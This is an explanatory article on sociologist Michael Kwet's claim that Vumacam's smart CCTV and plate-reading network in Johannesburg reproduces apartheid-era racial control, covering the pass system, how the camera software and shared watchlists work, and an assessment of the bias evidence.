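# Michael Kwet on smart CCTV, Vumacam and "AI-powered apartheid" in South Africa

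## Kwet's work, private security and the pass system

Michael Kwet is a sociologist who has written about camera surveillance in South Africa since 2017. In November 2019, Vice magazine published his article *Smart CCTV Networks Are Driving an AI-Powered Apartheid in South Africa*, about the privately owned cameras then going up across Johannesburg's suburbs. Smart CCTV networks connect video cameras and use software alongside human watchers to analyse the footage. Kwet argued that they expose Black people in those suburbs to a kind of control that recalls apartheid, the system of legal racial segregation that ended in 1994. He singled out the network of one company, Vumacam.

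### Kwet's career and writings

Kwet was a doctoral candidate in sociology at Rhodes University, studying digital technology in South African schools, when he wrote his first articles on surveillance. He completed the doctorate in 2019, and Vice introduced him that year as a visiting fellow of the Information Society Project at Yale Law School. A Center for the Humanities profile, *Michael Kwet*, for an event in April 2026, lists his current post as Senior Researcher at the Centre for Social Change of the University of Johannesburg. He also published a book, *Digital Degrowth* (2024).

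His writings on the subject, in order, are these:

- January 2017: CounterPunch's *Cmore* (2017) dealt with a state project, a platform that the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research built to merge data from drones, webcams and patrols, and that it had begun to try out with the police.
- May 2017: CounterPunch's *Apartheid in the Shadows* turned to private networks, with the mostly white suburb of Parkhurst (about 5,000 people) as the main case, and set out IBM's dealings with the apartheid government.
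- November 2019: the Vice article added Vumacam, the business history behind it, and a control room's log of the people whom the software had flagged during one shift.
- January 2020: The Intercept's *The Rise of Smart Camera Networks, and Why We Should Ban Them* (2020) carried the argument to American cities and developed a term from the Vice article, "plug-in surveillance networks", for networks that take in feeds from cameras belonging to shops, homes and other outside owners.
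- March 2021: SAIIA's *The City Surveillance State*, a briefing for the South African Institute of International Affairs, covered the City of Johannesburg's own control centre and its 512 cameras, drawing on interviews with the officials in charge.
- February 2023: *Surveillance in South Africa* (2023), his chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Race and Surveillance*, which he edited, gave the long history, from slave passes to present-day data systems.

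Most of this work is journalism or policy writing. It relies on Kwet's own interviews, some with residents who spoke under pseudonyms, and on material that companies and residents' associations put online. Kwet is also a campaigner who wants legal bans on much of what he describes, and he is openly socialist.

Kwet made the comparison with apartheid before most of the evidence about Vumacam appeared. He used it in a title in May 2017, and Vumacam went public only in February 2019. The Vice article opens with the same scene as the earlier piece, in which Parkhurst residents warn one another about "beggars and vagrants". The 2019 evidence therefore supports a view he already held. Other reporters have since taken up the theme. The Pulitzer Center's *South Africa's Private Surveillance Machine Is Fueling a Digital Apartheid*, a long investigation from 2022, quoted him and drew on separate interviews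 with Vumacam, its customers and its opponents.

### Why the suburbs buy protection

Vumacam's subscribers have mostly been private security companies, whose clients are residents, schools and businesses that pay for protection on top of what the police provide.

Kwet acknowledges the danger they face. He wrote in 2019 that South Africa had some of the highest rates of murder, assault, robbery and rape in the world. He also wrote that the murder rate had halved since 1994, and that surveys found fear of crime growing even as crime in general fell. In 2022 the Pulitzer Center put homicides per head at more than four times the American level. More recently, police officials told a committee of the Parliament of South Africa that organised, serious and violent crime had risen over several years. But reported serious crime fell by 4.3% in the 2024/25 financial year, according to ProtectionWeb's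 *SAPS tightens finances, but struggles with forensics, violence* (2025).

A survey report from the Human Sciences Research Council, which BusinessTech cited in *The public service that private companies are quietly taking over*, found that 22% of people trusted the police in 2024. The share who distrusted them rose from 40% in 2005 to 62% in 2024.

Who can pay for an alternative depends heavily on race. The Pulitzer Center, citing government statistics for 2015, reported that half the country lived in poverty and that 93% of those people were Black. Affluent suburbs surround the Johannesburg township of Alexandra. Townships are urban areas to which segregation confined Black South Africans, and most people in them are still poor. Households in such suburbs had high concrete walls, electric wire, guard dogs and alarms long before anyone offered them smart cameras.

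In 2019 Kwet put the number of private security officers in South Africa at 500,000, more than the police and the army combined, and the gap has widened since. The Institute for Security Studies' *Is South Africa's Police-to-Population Ratio Falling?* (2026) gives the latest official figures. Security companies employed 633,789 registered guards in 2026, while the national police had 182,676 staff, of whom 151,301 were police officers. That is more than four guards for every officer. The army would need about 450,000 members for the police and army together to match the number of guards.

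*Private security 'opens door to crime'* (Mabena, 2026) gives a slightly different September 2026 count of 637,675 active guards and 17,146 active companies. By either count the industry is still growing, since the Parliamentary Monitoring Group reports 577,444 guards for March 2023.

South Africa has other public forces besides the national police. The Institute for Security Studies lists about 15,000 people in six metropolitan police services, close to 9,000 crime prevention wardens in Gauteng (the province that contains Johannesburg), and various traffic and municipal officers. Private guards still far outnumber the national police and these other forces combined. But the guards' total includes people who watch over schools and business premises as well as the armed patrols that drive around the suburbs, so it is a poor measure of how heavily any one suburb is policed.

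The private security industry grew out of apartheid policing. According to the Pulitzer Center, the ruling National Party sent the police to control unrest against the government in the late 1970s. This took priority over ordinary policing, and private companies filled the gap. Later the police force, already short of resources, shrank further as a condition of post-apartheid reform, while government policy encouraged both the police and local communities to work with the companies.

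This history leaves out a period of police growth after 1994. Police staff rose by 65%, from 120,549 in 2002 to 199,345 in 2012, according to the Institute for Security Studies. Staff numbers then fell while the population grew from 52.3 million in 2012 to 63.5 million in 2026, so the number of police staff per 100,000 people dropped from 381 to 288. Private security expanded over much of the same period. The number of active security companies doubled in the ten years to 2024, from just over 8,000 to 16,453, as BusinessTech reported.

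Guards do not have the legal powers of the police, though the state does call on them. In June 2026 eNCA's *Private security to bolster police on 30 June* reported a plan to deploy half a million guards alongside 150,000 police on a single day. Guards ordinarily work for paying clients, which matters more to Kwet's argument than their numbers. A homeowner who dislikes how a patrol behaves can complain to the company or cancel the contract, but a builder or delivery driver passing through the same street has no contract with the company. Because the clients are mostly white and the workers passing through are mostly Black, disputes about private security in Johannesburg quickly become about race.

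### The pass system

The older form of control Kwet has in mind is the pass system, the colonial and apartheid rules that made Black South Africans carry documents controlling where they could live, work and move. He traces its development in the abstract of his handbook chapter, first posted as *Surveillance in South Africa* (2020). Paper passes came first, to police the movements of slaves and enforce labour contracts. To make evasion harder, various white authorities branded workers and livestock with symbols that they also entered in paper registers. Some areas introduced fingerprinting at the beginning of the twentieth century. Under apartheid, the National Party imported computers to fix every person's racial classification and keep detailed records on the African population. The legal basis for these practices disappeared only with the transition to democracy.

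Pass systems also existed outside South Africa. American slaveholders combined written passes with organised patrols, as Kwet notes in *The Golden Age of Racial Surveillance*, his introduction to the handbook, and British officials in India used passes against groups they had labelled "criminal tribes". South Africa's apartheid government, however, tried to run a pass system for most of the country's population, from one central office, well into the computer age.

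By then the pass was a booklet, officially called the reference book and known to the people who had to carry it as the dompas, or "dumb pass". Only Black people needed one, while white people could move freely. The government used it as an internal passport to keep the races apart and allocate labour by racial quota. Police could stop Black people, demand the pass and, as Kwet describes it, "do with them as they saw fit". This led to violence and imprisonment on a mass scale.

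Besides inspecting documents in the street, the police wanted to be able to take an identity number or a fingerprint and quickly find the person it belonged to, so the state kept its records at a Central Reference Bureau in Pretoria. Kwet takes his account of what went wrong from *Biometric State* (2014), by the historian Keith Breckenridge. The scheme could work only if the booklet in a person's pocket matched a file at the bureau. But people lost their booklets, burned them, tore out pages or forged new ones, and the bureau's backlog of registrations grew until the staff could not control it.

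The register meant to monitor everyone therefore failed, but the stops and arrests continued. An officer could lock up someone whose pass was missing or out of order without a quick answer from Pretoria. This matters for Kwet's comparison of the cameras with the passes, because the passes did great harm even though they never worked as their designers intended.

In *Apartheid in the Shadows*, Kwet traces IBM's role back to 1952, when the government ordered its first electronic tabulator, a machine for sorting and counting records, from IBM's South African subsidiary. The subsidiary leased specialised equipment from the head office in New York. In 1965 IBM bid for the contract to produce passbooks for the Black population and lost. But it won the contract for the "Book of Life", an identity document issued after 1970 that extended the state's record-keeping to white people, Indian people and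 those apartheid law classed as "coloured".

Kwet links IBM to the dompas through the national population register. He argues that the reference books became easier to administer once the government had put the register on computers. By his account, IBM did not make the dompas itself, but he writes that there is "ample evidence" that the state used IBM's technology to classify and segregate Black people and to strip them of their nationality.

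IBM has denied liability. In 2002 South Africans began a lawsuit against American corporations for directly supporting the apartheid regime's human rights violations, naming IBM as a supplier of the technology behind racial classification. Some plaintiffs were relatives of people whom the regime's agents had tortured, raped or murdered, often in connection with passbook offences. IBM defeated the case in the American courts in June 2016, so Kwet's claim about what the company supplied is a historical one, without a finding of legal responsibility to support it.

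Kwet connects IBM's history to the present through its work with the City of Johannesburg. In 2011, the City announced that IBM would help it with a five-year public safety strategy, including a data centre for predicting crime. Ten years later, in the SAIIA briefing, Kwet could report only that the partnership had ended with almost no publicity and that IBM equipment recorded the video from some of the City's cameras. These public cameras are separate from Vumacam's, and the Vice article does not mention IBM.

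Kwet calls the larger pattern "digital colonialism", which he defines in *Digital colonialism* as the use of digital technology to dominate another nation or territory politically, economically and socially. He means above all the power that foreign technology companies, most of them American, hold over poorer countries because they own the software, hardware and network connections those countries depend on. Nothias (2025), in *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, finds that scholars in law, computer science, anthropology and other fields also use the idea, and traces part of its development to digital rights activists in the Global South. The idea fits IBM better than Vumacam, a South African company that buys some of its equipment and software abroad. Kwet's 2019 charge was mainly about race and wealth within a single city.

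## How the camera network works

Johannesburg's suburbs had street cameras long before Vumacam existed. Kwet describes how the older systems sent blurry pictures over copper wire or Wi-Fi to a control room, where someone watched a panel of screens. Fibre-optic lines made sharp video possible, and software reduced how much of it people had to watch. Vumacam's contribution was mainly commercial. It installed cameras across many suburbs, connected them to one platform and rented out the feeds.

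### Fibre and the companies behind it

Video analytics works badly on blurry footage, and high-definition video needs more capacity than the old connections offered. A suburb that wanted software to analyse its street footage therefore needed fibre first. The chair of Parkhurst's residents' association told a Dutch broadcaster in 2015 that the suburb's fibre project "was actually born out of a security need", after a series of thefts. Vumatel, then a start-up, had pitched the project to Parkhurst in early 2014 for both home internet and cameras, and began laying cable that August.

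Kwet argues that the fibre's first purpose was surveillance, but the public heard only about home internet. This claim is too strong for Parkhurst, where residents attended a briefing in November 2014 on the fibre's security uses. It fits Fibrehoods better, because that company grew directly out of a camera business.

Fibrehoods' founder was Ricky Croock, later Vumacam's co-founder and chief executive. He ran CSS Tactical, a security company whose armed guards patrolled the suburbs. Around 2008 the company began using iSentry, the unusual-behaviour detection software that most Vumacam customers later adopted. Croock's family investment company, Imfezeko, had a stake in iSentry through the software's South African developer, ISDS. By 2010 CSS Tactical had 44 cameras in the small suburb of Dunkeld. Croock started laying fibre there about a year later to improve the pictures, and in 2013 he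 formed Fibrehoods, which also sold internet connections to households.

Vumatel bought Fibrehoods in 2016. Croock and Vumatel then created Vumacam to run the cameras, while Vumatel kept the fibre. Kwet dates Vumacam's founding to 2016, but *Vumacam defends Joburg smart camera network* (Mungadze, 2019) gives 2017.

Vumatel held 51% of the new company and Imfezeko 49%, as TechCentral reported at the public launch in February 2019. Murray Hunter, a former campaigner against the network, said in his lecture *Big 'Tsek* (2022) that Vumatel belonged to a holding company 55% owned by Remgro, an investment group linked to the billionaire Johan Rupert. So Vumacam's owners also had interests in the fibre and in iSentry. Kwet sees this as a plan to lock in customers and build a virtual monopoly, though Vumacam bought other parts from outside suppliers, including cameras from Hikvision of China and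 Axis of Sweden, and video management software from the Danish company Milestone.

### From video to alert

iSentry began in Australia. Kwet and the Pulitzer Center both report that its developers made it for the Australian military. CCTV Handbook's *Automated analytics with iSentry* (2016), which relies on the head of ISDS, instead mentions an Australian roads agency as an early customer. The agency wanted to know about anything odd on its highways. When an aeroplane made an emergency landing on one of them, competing systems raised no alert, because the plane was moving in the same direction as the traffic. iSentry flagged it, although nobody had written a rule about aeroplanes.

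The software works on a camera fixed to one scene. IntelexVision, which now sells it, says in its brochure *Empowering Human Capability Through Real-Time Behavioural Insights* that the software analyses patterns of pixels to learn how things normally move there, including their direction, speed and size. The Pulitzer Center puts the learning period at 100 hours of footage per camera, while IntelexVision says useful results start after 48 to 96 hours. The software then sends an alert when something departs far enough from the pattern.

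In a December 2019 statement published by IT-Online, Vumacam explained that a person tripping over and a person being mugged would both set off this kind of alert. Someone in a control room then has to decide whether a crime is happening. The dispute over racial bias starts with how the software determines what is normal, which depends on who usually passes the camera.

IntelexVision describes several steps between the first alert and the operator:

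- A separate set of neural networks examines frames from the clip and labels what is in them, such as a person or a vehicle.
- A rules engine considers the labels, the time of day and the size of the object, and may dismiss the alert or raise an alarm by itself. IntelexVision says that this can deal with up to 80% of alerts.
- The operator receives the remaining alerts, each with classified images and a clip of roughly five to ten seconds.

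This is the maker's general account of the product, and Vumacam's customers may set it up differently. They can also add fixed rules for each camera, such as a virtual tripwire that people should never cross or a zone where cars should never stop. Milestone Systems' product page *iSentry*, updated in September 2024, still featured Vumacam and one of its customers, the security company AI Surveillance, in its case studies.

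In 2022, Pulitzer Center reporters in AI Surveillance's control room watched the alerts appear one at a time in Proof 360, Vumacam's software platform. The alerts flagged a man for running, a woman for standing in a hall while texting and another woman for walking too close to a car. The operator dismissed all three. If the operator had clicked "Escalate", the alert would have gone to a dispatch team, which can text a guard on the site or call the police. The operator's choices also train iSentry, so it should produce fewer of the kinds of alerts that operators keep dismissing.

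Without such a filter, the network would be unmanageable. TechCentral put Vumacam's output at more than 120,000 hours of video a day, which is what 5,000 cameras produce running nonstop. Vumacam said in 2019 that its analytics cut the footage needing review to between 1% and 5%. That would still leave 1,200 to 6,000 hours a day, which would require 50 to 250 people watching at any given time, and the operators have little time for each clip.

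Investigators use BriefCam, an Israeli program, after an incident to summarise recorded video and search it by description, for example for people in red shirts or on bicycles. Vumatel's head of marketing told Kwet in 2018 that the aim was to let authorities search a particular road for a red shirt between one and two in the afternoon. Such a search doesn't require a name or face, and it covers everyone who passed the camera.

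### Reading number plates

Licence plate recognition is simpler than unusual-behaviour detection and appears to produce more arrests. According to network statistics that ITWeb reported, plate cameras account for 80% of arrests or successful interceptions. Kwet's best-known evidence concerns pedestrians, so it covers a part of the system that produces fewer of the results Vumacam advertises.

Suburbs usually put cameras that read number plates at their entrances and exits. Craighall and Craighall Park, two neighbouring suburbs that adopted Vumacam early, had 159 cameras in 2022, 70 of which read plates. The journalist Heidi Swart reported in *Here's how Johannesburg security cameras track you* that the network had 2,262 plate cameras by June 2021 and made about 9.68 million scans a day. Vumacam's more recent *About us* page gives 12 million reads a day and about 55,000 flagged vehicles, or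 roughly one flag for every 220 reads.

The software compares each plate with several lists of wanted vehicles. The police keep a national list of stolen vehicles and vehicles linked to crimes, and officers must open a docket before adding a plate. Security companies can add plates to their own private lists or to a list that all Proof 360 users share.

A company does not need a police case number to put a plate on the shared list. Vumacam's product software manager, Kelly de Ricquebourg, told the Pulitzer Center that getting a number could take up to 48 hours, by which time a robber would be long gone. If the plate has no case number after 48 hours, the system deletes it from the shared list. This limits how long a mistaken or malicious entry can circulate, but does not prevent a wrongful stop in the first two days. The rule does not apply to private lists, where an unverified plate can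 remain. Vumacam told Swart that it "cannot control how or what happens on private security databases", although it requires users to give a valid reason or case number for a search.

The system also stores the date, time and camera location of every scan for 30 days, even if the car is on no list. Swart found from Vumacam's marketing material that a user could enter any plate and see where the car had been. Vumacam called the charge that it tracked cars "wholly untrue", but in the same reply it accepted that its system could plot the locations of the cameras that had identified a plate.

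The disagreement is largely about the word "tracking". A plate camera cannot follow a car continuously as a satellite tracker does, but a list of timed sightings still shows much of its route. Vumacam's own website had described the software as "tracking every vehicle that passes an LPR camera". The company's argument about identity is stronger. Its network is not linked to the government's register of vehicle owners, so a scan alone does not reveal who owns the car, although the police can look up the owner.

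### Renting the feeds

In 2019 Vumacam's subscribers chose which cameras to rent and paid 730 rand, then about $50, per camera per month. At that price, renting all 159 cameras in Craighall and Craighall Park would cost about 116,000 rand a month. Vumacam had 50 security companies as subscribers by March 2021, and it has declined to publish later prices or customer numbers.

Subscribers must register with the private security regulator, pass Vumacam's vetting and accept periodic audits. Vumacam said in 2019 that subscribers could rewind and replay footage but not download it. It promised to store footage for up to 30 days, during which police officers and lawyers could ask for a permanent copy as evidence.

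Earlier camera systems each belonged to one residents' association, school or security company and covered only its suburb, so a getaway car disappeared from view once it crossed into the next area. On Vumacam's platform, a number plate that one company adds to the shared list can trigger an alert in another company's area. Kwet called the result "a network of CCTV networks". Security companies have a strong reason to join, since every new camera makes the platform more useful to all of them.

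Croock planned to extend this in 2022 by charging customers a flat fee for the whole network. They would be able to open any feed in the country while still limiting their alerts to their own area. Vumacam could then put up poles in places without a paying customer nearby, much as a mobile phone company builds for coverage.

Shopping centres, offices and households can also connect their existing camera systems to Vumacam's platform, Proof 360, which makes it an example of what Kwet calls a plug-in surveillance network. Croock said in 2020 that Vumacam was preparing its system for 100,000 cameras, according to Hunter.

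The footage has been used for insurance claims as well as crime. In 2018 Vumatel's head of marketing told Kwet that Vumacam had helped an insurance company with an alleged hit-and-run. The video showed that the claimant had sped through a roadblock and hit a wall, so the insurer did not have to pay. Hunter reports that Vumacam later took on insurers as clients.

Vumacam leaves the response on the street to its customers. It once stated on its website that it had no input into how clients monitored footage or reacted to it. When Swart (2021) asked about this for *Vumacam’s ‘hundreds of thousands of cameras’ will be watching you*, the company replied that it had to approve any software on the platform, and that clients could choose among the approved tools and configure them. Both statements can be true, because Vumacam decides which tools are available, and the security company decides which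 of them to use and whom to approach.

### From the camera to the guard

Suppose armed robbers drive away from a house in Craighall Park and a resident notes the number plate. The household's security company enters the plate in Proof 360's shared list. When the car passes the next plate-reading camera, the software matches the plate and alerts the companies that cover the area. An operator opens the image, and a dispatcher sends a patrol car or calls the police.

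Further sightings show which way the car is heading. Navic, a Vumacam partner that supplies plate-recognition tools, uses them to plot possible routes, which it passes to security companies and the police, according to Daily Maverick (2025). Their teams then stop and search the car, and they may arrive expecting violence. In one warning attached to an alert at AI Surveillance, police linked a car to several murders and said its occupants would not hesitate to shoot. A car listed by mistake would be tracked, stopped and searched in the same way, putting the people inside in danger.

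The pedestrian example comes from a shift report, the log that a control room keeps of its alerts. Hunter found entries from the report in a 2021 Vumacam business presentation. At 9.45 on the morning of 12 May 2020, an alert flagged a man standing in the middle of the road in Sandton, a business district north of central Johannesburg. The controller contacted the control room of Servest, the patrol company, which identified him as a beggar who worked at several intersections. The entry included a complaint that the metropolitan police had failed to remove him. The controller kept watching and recorded that everything was in order.

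Earlier that morning, at 7.16, another alert had flagged a group of men walking beside a road. Guards on the site described them as vagrants and removed them, and neither entry records a crime.

In both cases the software only registered that something in the picture was unusual. People then chose the words "beggar" and "vagrants" and decided what to do. An operator who doubts a plate alert can look for a case number, but the man in the road was on no list, so the controller could rely only on the guards' opinion of him.

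Sandton has since added staff to this chain. ProtectionWeb describes an offsite control room that runs Vumacam's software and sends alerts to the security company Night Guard. Servest has 36 "public safety ambassadors" in the area.

### Facial recognition

Vumacam has repeatedly denied using facial recognition. In its 2019 statement, the company said that none of its street cameras used the technology and that they were fixed, unable to zoom or tilt. In 2022 it told the Pulitzer Center that no provider's system was reliable enough for ethical use and that it would not consider one until the law regulated the technology properly. Its chief commercial officer, Michael Varney, repeated the denial in July 2023, TechCentral reported.

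Vumacam has not ruled out facial recognition for good. Ashleigh Parry, then its managing director, was asked about future use at the February 2019 launch and answered that "if we can go there, we will go there". Vumacam told Swart in 2021 that it stood by this position. Some of the software already supports facial recognition, since BriefCam has an option for it and Milestone's platform accepts add-ons that identify faces. The cameras are a bigger obstacle. NEC XON, a South African subsidiary of the Japanese facial recognition company NEC, once held tentative talks with Vumacam about adding the feature, but both companies said in 2022 that Vumacam's cameras were not suitable for it.

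NEC XON was meanwhile building a separate system with the security company Bidvest Protea Coin. It would compare faces from surveillance footage with 48,000 mugshots of people wanted for offences ranging from rhino poaching to bombing cash machines. The two companies hoped to share the system with other security firms, banks and government bodies.

NEC XON had already used facial recognition on people who were not criminal suspects. During the student protests of 2016, it collected protesters' faces from WhatsApp and social media and compared them with university databases of student photographs. The company said it wanted to find out whether the protesters were students and to prevent damage to property, not to stop the protests. According to the Pulitzer Center, the risk of a false match rises sharply with outdoor footage and is much greater for Black people. A street system built on mugshots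 could therefore lead guards to the wrong person.

What the companies do in 2026 is less certain, because Vumacam's 2023 denial is now more than three years old and the mugshot system was still under development when NEC XON described it in 2022. The two statements do show that the facial recognition project belonged to other firms in 2022, so evidence about it should not count as evidence about Vumacam's street cameras.

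### Growth since 2019

Vumacam launched with more than 900 working cameras and a plan for 15,000 across Johannesburg, at a cost of about 500 million rand. It expected to install most of them within 12 months but fell far short, partly because the city's roads agency held up permits for new poles.

More of the network's growth may now come from cameras owned by others. When the Gauteng provincial government gained access to the network in February 2024, Vumacam could also draw on 5,000 partner cameras around the country, according to Engineering News' *Vumacam partners with Gauteng government to provide surveillance access*.

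| Date | Cameras | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | More than 900 | TechCentral |
| Later in 2019 | 2,000 | Kwet |
| September 2021 | More than 5,000 | Swart |
| April 2022 | More than 6,600, of which over 5,000 in Johannesburg | Pulitzer Center |
| February 2024 | More than 6,000 in Gauteng, plus 5,000 partner cameras nationwide | Engineering News |
| About 2025 | More than 7,000 in Gauteng | Vumacam |

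The latest figure, which covers a whole province, is less than half the original target for just one city. Most of the increase came before 2022.

Vumacam began expanding into Tshwane, the municipality that includes Pretoria, in July 2023. Vumacam's *Welcome to a new era* later reported more than 150 active poles there and a plan to double that number.

Vumacam has been slower to cover the townships. In August 2019 it announced that it would cover Alexandra, and Croock agreed to sponsor cameras worth 5 million rand. But Vumacam generally built where it had paying customers, and in 2022 the Pulitzer Center found that Soweto, Johannesburg's best-known township, had fibre but no Vumacam cameras. In 2024 Vumacam and the provincial government promised to extend coverage to townships, informal settlements and hostels. The company's total for Gauteng does not show how far this expansion has progressed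 in Alexandra or elsewhere.

In 2025, Vumacam announced a partnership with Drone Force to supplement its fixed cameras with drones that operators can launch remotely from docking stations, IT-Online reported.

Smart CCTV in Johannesburg extends beyond Vumacam. Community Active Protection (CAP), a non-profit security provider, monitors almost 5,000 cameras using software and human operators, according to Gadget's *CAP AI cameras look beyond security* (2026). It now offers businesses the same kind of analysis to check whether workers wear hard hats and map how customers move around a shop. CAP was buying access to Vumacam's feeds in one suburb in 2019, so its cameras and Vumacam's may overlap.

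## The argument that the cameras reproduce racial control

Kwet argues that mostly white suburbs fund the cameras, which watch Black workers and passers-by. He says that software trained on such a suburb and on its guards' judgements then treats Black people as anomalies. As evidence that this was already happening, he cites a control room's log and a suburban security manager's remarks. He concludes that the cameras work like the dompas. A reader could accept his account of who funds the cameras and whom they watch but reject the rest of the argument.

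Vumacam replied on 3 December 2019, eleven days after the Vice article appeared. Its chief executive, Ricky Croock, had answered Kwet's questions beforehand but refused to go on the record. Mungadze reported the company's statement as a response to Vice, and IT-Online published the text. Vumacam made these points about race and profiling:

- Its street cameras do not use facial recognition.
- It does not profile people.
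- It keeps no databases about individual citizens and does not plan to create any.
- iSentry is "completely non-biased". Nobody programmed it to identify race or told it what to count as unusual, so it cannot carry programmed bias.
- The software reduces the human part in monitoring, and with it human bias over race or gender.

Kwet's article had reported that Vumacam was not using facial recognition, so the denial did not contradict him. The statement did not mention the log.

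### Who pays and who is watched

Reporters for the Pulitzer Center agreed with Kwet on this point in 2022, writing that the people who could afford surveillance were mostly white, while those who had no say in it were mostly Black. Hunter, citing a national crime survey, wrote that only one in ten South Africans were clients of private security.

Residents at least had some chance to object. In the suburb of Emmarentia, a security company called a meeting about the cameras, and around fifty people came. A resident told Kwet that even full attendance would not have been enough, because the cameras would also film the many people who drove through the suburb but lived elsewhere.

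Supporters of the cameras told Kwet that the system was neutral because it would flag anyone who loitered, walked suspiciously or moved in a group. Vumacam's spokesperson, Cathryn Pearman, told the Pulitzer Center that crime holds back investment and growth, so surveillance aimed at crime helps to create jobs and relieve poverty. If she is right, the cameras also benefit people who don't pay for them.

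Neither reply disputes who pays, but a difference in funding does not prove unequal treatment. The cameras also film white residents, and the plate readers scan every car. Kwet's charge of racial control therefore depends on whom the system picks out and what happens to them afterwards.

### Can software that ignores race be biased?

Meredith Broussard, who wrote *Artificial Unintelligence*, told Kwet that biased results were to be expected. She said AI often takes on the assumptions of the small, homogeneous groups of engineers who build it. She also said that when the training footage comes from a mostly white neighbourhood, Black and brown people "are going to look like anomalies". Kwet added that control room operators could also introduce bias, because those who more readily treat Black or poor people as suspicious would pass that habit on to the software.

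Vumacam's reply mainly addresses the engineers' prejudices, which have less opportunity to influence the system if nobody wrote a rule about race. The reply is weaker on the other two points.

iSentry's core method belongs to a family that researchers call outlier detection: the program learns a pattern from unlabelled data and flags whatever lies far from it. According to *FairOD* (2020), this can lead to unjust flagging of minorities simply because they are statistically rare. Nor does it help much to withhold race from the program, since other features can reveal it, a problem that *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026) treats as well documented. In a suburb where residents mostly drive and workers mostly walk, being on foot is such a feature.

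Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, give a definition that helps here. A detector is fair if

P(flag | C, G, O) = P(flag | C)

where C stands for the features that bear on real risk, G for features that go with group membership, and O for irrelevant ones. Once C is known, in other words, nothing else about a person should change the chance of a flag. iSentry does not measure C. It learns only how things usually move, so a builder who sits down on the kerb for lunch may trigger an alert whatever his intentions.

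The three researchers tested four detectors on simulated data for two groups of 1,000 people, with the same rate of true outliers in each. They then distorted one group's data, for example by deleting some of its members or making its measurements noisier. Every detector, including one built to be fair, showed fairness problems under some of the distortions. The same conditions can arise without data errors if one group is smaller or more varied than another.

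Results on real images are more mixed. Livanos and Davidson (2024), in *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, ran two detectors on 63,233 photographs of well-known people and compared how often each flagged people with and without a given attribute. In more than 70% of the comparisons, the two rates differed by less than a fifth, but there were large exceptions. In a set of celebrity portraits, one detector flagged bearded people at more than three times the rate of others, while the second flagged them at 1.27 times the rate. Livanos and Davidson's earlier work found that the outliers in celebrity portraits were overwhelmingly men and people of colour.

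Unfairness was worse when the detector treated a narrower range of portraits as normal. This is a reason to worry about a camera that learns what is normal from a single quiet street, although iSentry analyses movement rather than portraits.

These studies show that learning without labels can produce unequal results, but not that iSentry does. Broussard's prediction also depends on who passes the camera, which may be quite different from who lives nearby. If most people on foot are Black workers, the software learns to treat their walking as normal, and a white jogger may stand out instead.

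Accounts of what operators contribute also conflict. Vumacam presented iSentry as learning by itself, while Kwet wrote that operators' continuing input trains it on what is normal for each camera. The head of ISDS, iSentry's South African developer, told CCTV Handbook in 2016 that there was "no human interference in the learning process". But according to the same article, the system keeps learning as operators dismiss alerts, and sends fewer of them.

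The software most likely learns automatically in its first days, and operators influence what it learns after that. If operators routinely dismissed alerts about a white resident with a dog but kept those about a Black man waiting at a gate, the software could learn to suppress the first kind and keep sending the second, even without a category for race. No published test shows whether this happens in Johannesburg.

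"Unsupervised" also describes only part of the product. IntelexVision's brochure lists age and gender estimation, but not race, among the specialised uses of the neural networks that label the product's alerts. The company names Vumacam as an iSentry customer in its *Vumacam Case Study*, but the brochure may describe newer features than Vumacam's clients had in 2019.

### The shift report of October 2014

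The log that Kwet found is a shift report for the day shift of Tuesday 14 October 2014. Fibrehoods, Croock's earlier company, had posted it online. It lists 14 incidents involving 28 "suspicious" people, all of them Black, in a suburb where most residents were white. Among them were:

- an electrician on his way out of work
- a group of five walkers
- someone sitting in the road
- men delivering mail
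- construction workers unloading bricks

In several cases the control room notified security and "closely monitored" the people concerned. Hunter writes that none of the 28 was doing anything wrong.

The log covers a single shift at a company that came before Vumacam, although both had the same founder and used the same software. Its greatest weakness is that it has no count of who walked past. Kwet compares the people in the log with the suburb's residents, but the proper comparison is with the people in front of the cameras on a working Tuesday, when many residents would have been out and builders, domestic workers and couriers would have been around.

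If pedestrians were flagged at random, the chance that all 28 people flagged would be Black would depend heavily on the share of pedestrians who were Black. It would be about 5% (0.9 to the power of 28) if that share were 90%, but about 1 in 270 million (0.5 to the power of 28) if it were 50%.

That calculation treats the 28 people as independent cases, but they were not. Five people walking together are likely to set off a single alert, and the members of a building crew may well all be Black. Counting each incident once roughly corrects for this.

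| Black share of pedestrians | Chance that all 28 people are Black | Chance if each of the 14 incidents counts once |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 24% | 49% |
| 90% | 5% | 23% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 50% | 1 in 270 million | 1 in 16,000 |

The log is therefore very strong evidence against random flagging if the pedestrians were evenly mixed by race, but weak evidence if nearly all of them were Black. Kwet gives no count that would show which was the case, and Vumacam's statement contains no figures on whom the software flags.

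Even with a count, one could not tell from the log which choices were the software's and which were the operators'. CCTV Handbook reported that iSentry filtered out about 97% of footage at CSS Tactical, Croock's security company. For CSS Tactical's 44 cameras in Dunkeld in 2010, the remaining 3% of a twelve-hour shift would be about 16 hours of video. Fourteen incidents are few by comparison, so operators had probably dismissed most alerts and written up only a few. If so, the pattern may reflect the operators' judgement.

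Part of Kwet's complaint holds even if the software flags people at random. An electrician leaving work and men there to deliver the suburb's mail still ended up in a log of suspicious people. If Black workers do most of the walking, they will be monitored most, even by an algorithm that treats all pedestrians alike. How much harm this does depends on the response to each alert. If an operator dismisses one after a few seconds, the person flagged may never know of it.

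The response went further in the two Sandton log entries of 12 May 2020, in which guards removed men as "vagrants" and a controller kept watch on a "beggar". Hunter does not give the men's race.

These entries are better evidence about Vumacam than the 2014 log because they come from the company's own network. They date from more than two months before the official launch of the district's camera system, which Sandton Central (2021), the district's management body, puts at 1 August 2020. Two entries are too few to show how often guards removed people, but Vumacam included them in a presentation of its services, so it evidently did not consider them embarrassing. Hunter blames more than the software, which he thinks at best copies the injustices already around it.

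### Profiling by people

Some of Kwet's most direct evidence concerns private guards more than algorithms. In 2014 James Bowling held the security portfolio in Parkhurst, the suburb described at the start of the Vice article. Around May he told residents that private guards would stop and search people who "look out of place". "We're going to be profiling people," he said, adding that the suburb had to take control "rather than let outside people control us".

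Bowling explained the plan at a briefing that November. A security company could photograph people who frequented the suburb and take their fingerprints with a mobile device. With help from the police and private companies, it could then build profiles to use if someone became "a problem". Another speaker acknowledged that people in the street had no duty to answer guards, but thought an intimidating vehicle and big guns could disrupt crime. He said "you raise a flag" if someone gave no valid reason for being there.

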